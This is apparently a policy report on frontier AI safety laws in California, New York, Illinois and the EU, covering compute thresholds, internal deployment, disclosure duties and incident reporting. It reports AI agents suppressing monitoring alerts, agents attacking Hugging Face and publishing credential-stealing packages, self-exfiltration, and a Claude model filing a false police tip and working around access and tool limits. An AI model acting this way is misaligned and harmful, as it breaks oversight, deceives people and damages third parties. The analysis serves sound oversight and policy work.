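The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Suppose the start-up in the table fine-tunes its copy to remove the refusals to help with weapons, using about one part in 170,000 of the original training compute. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself used, so the start-up does not qualify. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission chose a high figure to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. That is sensible for those businesses, but a modification that uses little compute can still be dangerous. The original developer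 keeps its duties, and the EU's open-source exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The retailer's exemption from the state laws is easy to defend, since high revenue doesn't make a small model dangerous. The start-up with no revenue is more worrying. It could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything, and the states would not require it to have a safety framework. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, but not to which can train a powerful model, because investors can pay for the training.

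State and EU rules can apply to foreign developers. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which includes those of a Beijing laboratory that sells access to New Yorkers, though it exempts academic research at the state's own universities. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that if a European firm builds a foreign developer's model into a product, the foreign developer must still meet the EU's obligations for models unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. Enforcement is difficult because an attorney general has little power over a company with no staff or assets in the country, especially one that only posts its weights online, and would struggle to establish how much computing it used.

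### Testing for capability instead

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that critics expected this fixed threshold to become obsolete. It might cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

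Some legislators tried thresholds based on spending. A Michigan bill would have applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in total and at least $5 million on a single model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's act originally combined the 10^26 test with a $100 million cost test before switching to California's definition. Spending tests have much the same weakness as compute tests, with the added problem that the price of computing changes.

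A capability test would measure what a model can do. In July 2025, a draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adopt a different threshold based on benchmark scores, development cost or company size. The final act leaves any change to the legislature. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify this.

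Capability tests work poorly as regulatory thresholds because their results come late and depend on the tester's effort. A company knows its computing budget before training but learns what the model can do only afterwards, when its staff may already be using it. A developer that escapes regulation with a low score also has little reason to test thoroughly. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score, and Charnock and colleagues say that two tests of programming and AI research skill, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be close to that point for the most capable models. The European Commission concluded that it could not write a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, although it may use benchmarks later.

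The EU's combination of compute and capability criteria seems the best available option. Companies must notify the Commission of models above a compute threshold, and evidence about capability can then move a model in or out of the stricter category. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold, so the distilled model in the table could still be placed in that category. But the panel and the Commission have to know that the model exists, and they may not if it never leaves the company.

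### Why release is the wrong trigger

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a working system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees may use versions trained to comply with any request, and may let them change the company's code or launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely late in its development, after a 24-hour period of alignment testing.

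Suppose a company's researchers rely on a new model to design and launch training runs for its successor, but the company never sells access to it. All three state laws require a transparency report no later than when the developer "deploys" a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to outside evaluators for testing doesn't count. So the company never has to produce the report, however capable the model is and however much the company depends on it. The model can still affect the public, because it helps shape the next released model. If it is misaligned, it could also sabotage safety research or corrupt its successor's training data.

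The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, has a similar problem. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban developers that don't comply from deploying models outside their own custody. Kwon and Casper say this would leave no way to enforce the duty for a model that stays inside the company.

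### What the states require for internal use

The three states partly close this gap with separate duties for large frontier developers. Each developer's safety framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

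The company must then send the state a summary of any such risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the company can set a different schedule by notifying the office in writing. New York's office must agree to any change in schedule. In Illinois, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency. All three states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public-records requests.

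The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that has done none may have nothing to summarise. The pressure to assess the risk comes from the framework. The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework duty until 1 January 2028 but set no separate start date for the summaries, so they appear to be due from 2027. This mismatch may matter little in practice, because California's framework duty already applies to the same large developers.

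### The remaining gaps

It is unclear when internal use becomes regulated. None of the state laws defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs or how far the company relies on its output. EU law is also unclear. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, but a recital to the AI Act extends this to a model that its developer builds into a system and puts into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models in operational use. The European Commission treats internal use as covered if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. It is uncertain whether this includes a model that only writes research code.

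Internal models can also change faster than the reporting schedule. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company decides what counts as a substantial change and can treat each step as minor. The EU's Code of Practice is more responsive because it requires an updated report when capabilities change materially, but it also relies on the developer's judgement.

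The hardest gap to close is that officials can't easily find out which models a company is running internally. These models don't attract the complaints, press coverage and outside researchers that released models do. A power to request documents is of limited use to an official who doesn't know which model to ask about. Registration in New York and Illinois identifies the companies but not their internal systems, and the quarterly summaries need not include the underlying test results.

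Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as consequential work the company relies on, or on whether it can access sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well but depends on the company's own description of the system. A threshold based on the total computing used to run a model internally would be easier to verify, but might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Under any such rule, detailed reports could leak trade secrets, and a broad definition could burden ordinary experiments because testing, research and everyday use overlap inside a laboratory.

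### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose specific disclosures to fill out the summaries. They also define internal deployment more broadly, to include publicly available models that the company uses for privileged work such as AI research or generating training data. Otherwise, the definition would no longer cover a company's main coding model once it went on sale.

| Category | Example of what to disclose | Main concern for developers |
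|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and the share of internal computing they use | Competitors learn about research strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Tasks the models do, and how long they run without human direction | Exposure of proprietary methods, and bad publicity |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring in place, and attempts to defeat it | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to evade it |
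| Governance | Prohibited uses, and who has access | Evidence of weak internal controls |

If companies can't report everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four disclosures: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last would be especially informative because it shows how much of the next model's development no person has checked. They suggest that companies report every 90 days or after a significant change, whichever comes first. The public would get a general account, and only regulators or trusted outsiders would get sensitive details.

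This would make the summaries much more useful, but officials would still have to take the company's word for their contents. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because the frameworks developers publish create a written record. That seems optimistic, since a record deters lying only if someone can compare it with the facts.

Outsiders can sometimes make that comparison. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 METR also published the first review of internal-deployment risk to span several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their strongest internal models. Both efforts depended on the companies' consent,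 but from 2028 Illinois's yearly audit will cover the internal-use duties whether or not a company agrees.

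## Duties to disclose safety practices and test results

Auditors and officials can hold a company to its safety practices much more easily once it has written them down. A disclosure duty may require a developer to publish its practices and test results, or to file them confidentially with an authority. The law can also protect employees who report information their company has withheld.

Suppose an AI company's tests show that its new model gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus. The company can publish that the model crossed a danger threshold and describe the safeguards it added, but it can't safely publish the test questions and the model's answers. It could file those with an authority that keeps them secret. If managers withhold the result, outsiders will probably learn of it only if the biologist who ran the test is willing to tell them.

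### Why California chose disclosure

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required more than paperwork from developers of the most expensive models. They would have had to build in a way to shut the models down completely, hire an auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A California State Assembly analysis quotes the veto message, in which Newsom agreed that the state needed safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors" but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

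Newsom then convened a group of researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote, proposed a "trust but verify" approach. The state would trust companies to design their own precautions, because they know most about their models. In return, the companies would disclose their practices and findings, and others would check them. One of the report's historical cases is the tobacco industry, whose companies had evidence of harm long before the public did.

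*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. Disclosure is meant to address this by producing evidence in the meantime. The guide is a sympathetic account, since one of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the 2025 working group and later joined Anthropic.

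The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the resulting bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened the bill. The wish to gather evidence first and the industry's lobbying both favored a mild law, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

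### What a developer must publish in California

The main document is the safety framework. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics:

1. following national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
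3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing those results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure staff follow the framework
10. managing risks from internal use

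The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company could set a danger threshold that no foreseeable model would reach, publish it and apply it faithfully. It could probably also satisfy the fifth item by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors.

The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risks, which the Act limits to three ways a model could cause mass harm. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. None of these covers a chatbot that encourages one teenager to commit suicide. Yet *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least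 eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and other users by November 2026.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", which the Act does not define, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must provide a transparency report containing basic facts with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework.

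The developer can put the contents of its transparency report in a system card, the document in which laboratories describe a model and its test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that publishing such cards had already become common, so the transparency report adds little work for most large developers. The bigger change is that a company can no longer quietly stop publishing this information.

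Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act doesn't require them to send that text to anyone. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

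Incident reports go to the state in confidence, as the internal-use summaries do.

### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the problem, but not reports to journalists.

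Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Each director and officer sees the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. If an employee sues over retaliation, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

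The weak point is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the virus example, the biologist who ran the test would qualify, but an engineer who came across the result while fixing a database probably would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. That law would cover a report that the company had breached its own framework, because SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful, but not a report of a danger that the framework never mentioned.

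### New York and the EU compared

New York's disclosure duties differ from California's mainly in the disclosure statement that large developers must keep on file. In the EU, the most detailed duties are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which applies to models with systemic risk.

| Item | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
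|---|---|---|---|
| Who the company is | No filing | Disclosure statement with names, addresses, owners and contact details | No equivalent statement, though the AI Act requires notice of a model that reaches 10^25 operations |
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | As in California | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction; autonomous cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | As in California | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; any others the company identifies |
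| Danger thresholds | The company's choice | As in California | The company's choice, but it must define tiers of risk |
| Changes to the framework | Public, with a justification, within 30 days | As in California | To the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog and reasons |
| Report on each model | Public summary of assessments and results, by release | As in California | Full report to the AI Office, normally by release; public summary on the same condition as for the framework |
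| Employee reports | Special protection for safety staff | Left to general labour law | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, officials get more information than they do under California law, and the public gets less. Officials at the EU's AI Office can read the full test results, while outside researchers may get only a summary, or nothing. In California, officials and researchers see the same web page, with the same redactions.

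New York's disclosure statement contains no safety information, but from January it will give state officials a list of companies that accept that they are covered. California's SB 53 does not require companies to register, so anyone trying to work out what share of covered companies have complied must first guess which ones are covered.

### What companies have published since January 2026

Most leading developers have now published a safety framework online. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how these documents change. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced individual commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment required, such as its scope or who had to act, and then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment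 had changed, and in which direction.

The main measure is the share of material changes that such a reader would miss:

(changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only in part) ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's 2026 revision, for example, made 21 material changes. The company's account clearly identified three, hinted at five and left out 13, so 18 of the 21, or 86 percent, were not clearly disclosed. Across the eight revisions that came with some account, 252 of 392 changes, or 64 percent, were not clearly disclosed. That overall share falls to 30 percent if hints count as disclosure.

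Of 306 changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Readers would have missed 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, but only 52 percent of those that strengthened them. One Google DeepMind threshold covered models that speed up AI research "substantially", such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the figure and the dates, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

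SB 53's duty to justify changes does not seem to have helped. Readers would have missed 60 percent of material changes in the three revisions completed before January 2026 and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. xAI made 44 material changes between December 2025 and June 2026 and published no account of them. This appears to conflict with the 30-day rule, although Zhu draws no legal conclusion. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

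These percentages are less precise than they look. Zhu worked alone and used language models for much of the initial classification and all of the independent checks. Counting by section instead of by commitment also lowers the 64 percent figure to 49 percent. The finding that most changes weaken commitments is more reliable because it held when different models classified a sample.

A similar California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data since January 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted something. OpenAI's short document describes its sources in terms as broad as "publicly available data", and Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services. A company can apparently meet a loosely worded duty without telling readers much.

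### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI denies both accusations, and no court has ruled on either.

The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "high", a level at which the company's framework requires special safeguards against misaligned behaviour. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no sign of these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. SB 53 doesn't settle whose reading of an ambiguous framework counts. If the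 company's reading counts, a vaguely worded commitment will be very hard for the company to violate.

The September accusation concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. The framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in a risk tier from one to three in each of the four risk categories that the EU Code names. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

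OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project points out that the older document has no assessment for loss of control. SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise any catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework, which would weaken any argument that OpenAI promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. Either OpenAI left the assessments out of the report or it did not make them.

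Still, disclosure partly worked in this case. A small non-profit compared two public documents and found a discrepancy it could not have found a year earlier.

### Whether disclosure produces the evidence later rules need

A legislator who wanted to turn good practice into a legal minimum would need to compare companies, track each company over time and know whether its claims were true. The published documents help with the first two tasks, but less than they could. Each company defines its own thresholds, so "high" risk at one laboratory may not match the top tier at another. Tracking a company over time requires work like Zhu's, which took a codebook and several rounds of checking.

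Disclosure duties are weakest at ensuring that what companies report is true. California's SB 53 provides for no audits, inspections or government tests, although Ziosi and colleagues describe it as giving government bodies power to verify companies' claims. The attorney general has general investigative powers and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026, but this followed a serious incident and was not a routine check (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In the Act's first year, California has relied on companies' claims much more than it has verified them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent", where verified compliance is needed.

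The first yearly summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports, which are some of the most useful information, are due from 1 January 2027. Both will combine cases and remove names. Ziosi and colleagues list basic choices that California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be. They want the state to go beyond SB 53 by building up independent evaluation and preparing for AI that automates AI research.

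The evidence has influenced policy in at least one case. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 and it disclosed the incident. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company, which had lobbied against the bill, now wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. But this evidence came from an incident that another company had noticed, and the safety framework did little to reveal the problem beforehand.

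### Companies write their own standards

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini and Nolan that, for AI companies, it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI would not be accused over missing risk tiers if it had never promised any, so a cautious lawyer would advise the next company to promise less. Zhu found that most revisions weaken companies' commitments, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove that legal caution is the cause.

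Defenders reply that officials don't yet know the right thresholds, and that a bad standard is harder to correct in law than on a company's website. They also point out that journalists, customers and rivals can see when a company's commitments are weak. This argument is persuasive for the thresholds but less so for the structure of the documents. The EU Code specifies four risks and a system of tiers but lets companies set the levels. California could do the same without claiming to know what level of danger is unacceptable.

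### Legitimate secrets

Publishing a detailed account of how a laboratory detects misuse would help people evade detection, and publishing test results related to biological weapons could itself be dangerous. Disclosure could also expose trade secrets. xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's training data law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

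Redaction solves most of this problem, as long as someone can check that a company isn't using it to hide embarrassing information. In California nobody routinely checks, whereas the EU's AI Office receives the full text. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could publish redacted versions of their confidential quarterly internal-use reports, which would save them writing a second document.

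### The price of candour

A company that discloses safety problems may be giving its opponents evidence. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging among other things that its safety promises were deceptive. Boone reports that Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI disclosed in one that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and found in another that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

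The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so the story would probably have come out whatever OpenAI published. The suit therefore does not simply punish OpenAI for its honesty. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53.

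Even so, the Act does little to protect candid companies. Its good-faith exception covers honest mistakes in a company's statements but not truthful admissions of failure. Legislators could bar the state from using such admissions in court, but companies might then make them mainly to gain protection. Confidential filing is better for the most sensitive findings because it at least keeps private plaintiffs and competitors from obtaining them through public records requests.

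### The case for a narrow law

Opponents of wider duties argue that small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the cost. OpenAI made this argument in a 2025 letter to Newsom. When the company changed its position a year later, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control firm AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could become a "moat" protecting established developers but might also be necessary.

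OpenAI has complained about the cost of securing and monitoring models during research, which is far higher than the cost of describing them. Charnock and colleagues expect each report to add fairly little cost for companies that already write system cards, but they did not measure it. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument about small companies therefore supports keeping that limit, but it is a poor reason to keep the documents vague.

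The better argument for a narrow law is political, since it has a better chance of passing. SB 1047 would have done more, but it never became law. SB 53 passed, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since followed it.

This law could be more useful and still be narrow. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text, which takes a few minutes to produce with ordinary word-processing software, would show every edit but not which ones matter. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most revisions of its main framework, but it did not publish one for the largest revision, which made 86 material changes.

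## Duties to report incidents

A safety framework sets out what a company intends to do, but officials also need to know when things go wrong anyway. Incident-reporting laws require developers to tell them.

A law requiring companies to report incidents has to define which events count and what triggers the reporting deadline. It also has to name an authority to receive the reports and specify how far officials can use them against the company or share them. The authority then needs a use for the information, such as investigating the cause or warning other developers.

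Who receives incident reports affects how candid companies are likely to be. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and compares those run by regulators with those run by agencies that have no regulatory role. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with events such as wildfires and earthquakes. The EU's go to the AI Office, which supervises the companies that report to it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that EU regulators may share some of what they learn with their American counterparts.

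### Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities

Suppose a company tests an AI agent on a network it believes is sealed off from the internet. If the agent gets out and deletes patient records at a hospital, that is an incident. If it gets out and tries to delete the records, but fails because the hospital has shut down the server for maintenance that night, that is a near miss. If it stays inside the test network and breaks into a copy of the server there, the company has found a dangerous capability.

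An incident that deletes medical records may endanger patients, so officials need to know about it within hours. A near miss harms no one, but it exposes the same fault in the test network as a harmful incident would, and other developers may have that fault too. Short reporting deadlines are poorly suited to dangerous capabilities, because testers often identify them from weeks of results, and the company may publish them in its system card anyway.

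Early proposals covered all of these but made reporting voluntary. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress for a national hub to collect reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. A more recent bill, H.R. 9333, would have the federal standards agency NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's summary, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The states made reporting compulsory, but mainly for events that have already hurt people.

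### The laws and bills compared

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which must reach the mass-casualty or billion-dollar scale that defines such a risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It requires no harm, and deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

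The Institute for Law & AI considers these thresholds too high or too uncertain. If a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would often have no duty to report the theft because nobody had yet been hurt. A developer also cannot judge with confidence whether one episode of deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk. After the attack on Hugging Face, California's Executive Order N-9-26 directed a state agency to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control.

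Two bills in Congress go further. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require developers to report stolen weights or loss of control even when no injury results. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July, and it also covers audits and registration. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill allows 72 hours for a report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The bill does not define loss of control, so a developer would have to decide whether an agent that ignores one instruction qualifies.

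Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is broader still, covering near misses and dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. The Commerce Department would choose which models it applies to and could use capability as one test. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and referral to a House committee on 25 June as the latest step.

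| Law or bill | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Access to weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, in an act that closely tracks California's | 72 hours |
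| Illinois AISMA, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, including deception of the developer as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
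| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Any unauthorised access to weights, or change to or theft of them; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception as in California | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Moran's bill | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights and credible attempts at it; dangerous cyber, weapons or AI-research capabilities; near misses | 7 days from knowing or reasonably believing; sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way |

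A short deadline works best when the first report can be brief and a fuller one follows, since a company three days into an incident rarely knows the cause. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach. Kodama and Chen explain that a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. California allows the longest time, 15 days, which seems more than necessary because it requires the least information. The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description, and later updates are optional.

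### The dispute over serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. Under the Act, a model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a particular set-up that puts the model to use. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose, and when they added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they did not adapt the definition.

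About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody died, and nothing public suggests a serious breach of fundamental rights. Hugging Face is also not critical infrastructure under EU law. That leaves "serious harm to property" as a ground for reporting, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, "property" in the rules for AI systems seems to mean physical objects. On this reading, a developer need not report a cyberattack that damages only data, however large the attack.

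The European Commission reads the term more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Institute infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice also requires a report if a company's model led, even indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty's purpose supports this view, since reports are meant to tell the AI Office about dangers it cannot otherwise see. EU courts interpret a provision by its purpose and context as well as its wording.

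Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A company could fairly object that it should be able to tell from the Act itself what it must report, especially when it can be fined for mistakes. The Commission's view will probably prevail in practice, because the Commission alone enforces these duties, but until a court rules, a company has a respectable argument for not reporting.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

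It is also unclear whether companies must report incidents involving models they never put on sale, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident more clearly within the Act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the incident.

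A narrow reading would also weaken the AI Office's powers to request documents and test models, because the office has to know that something happened before it can ask the right questions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the broader argument that the Act assumes an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that neither assumption suits agents that act on their own across many websites.

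### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

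The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not prohibited submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip marked as spam in their records and that it had never reached investigators.

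It is unclear whether SB 53 covers Haiku, because the duty applies to incidents involving a frontier model and Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used to train Haiku. The Institute for Law & AI raises the same doubt about OpenAI's internal model and recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. The table applies the laws' definitions to three of the disclosed behaviours, on the assumption that each law covers the model.

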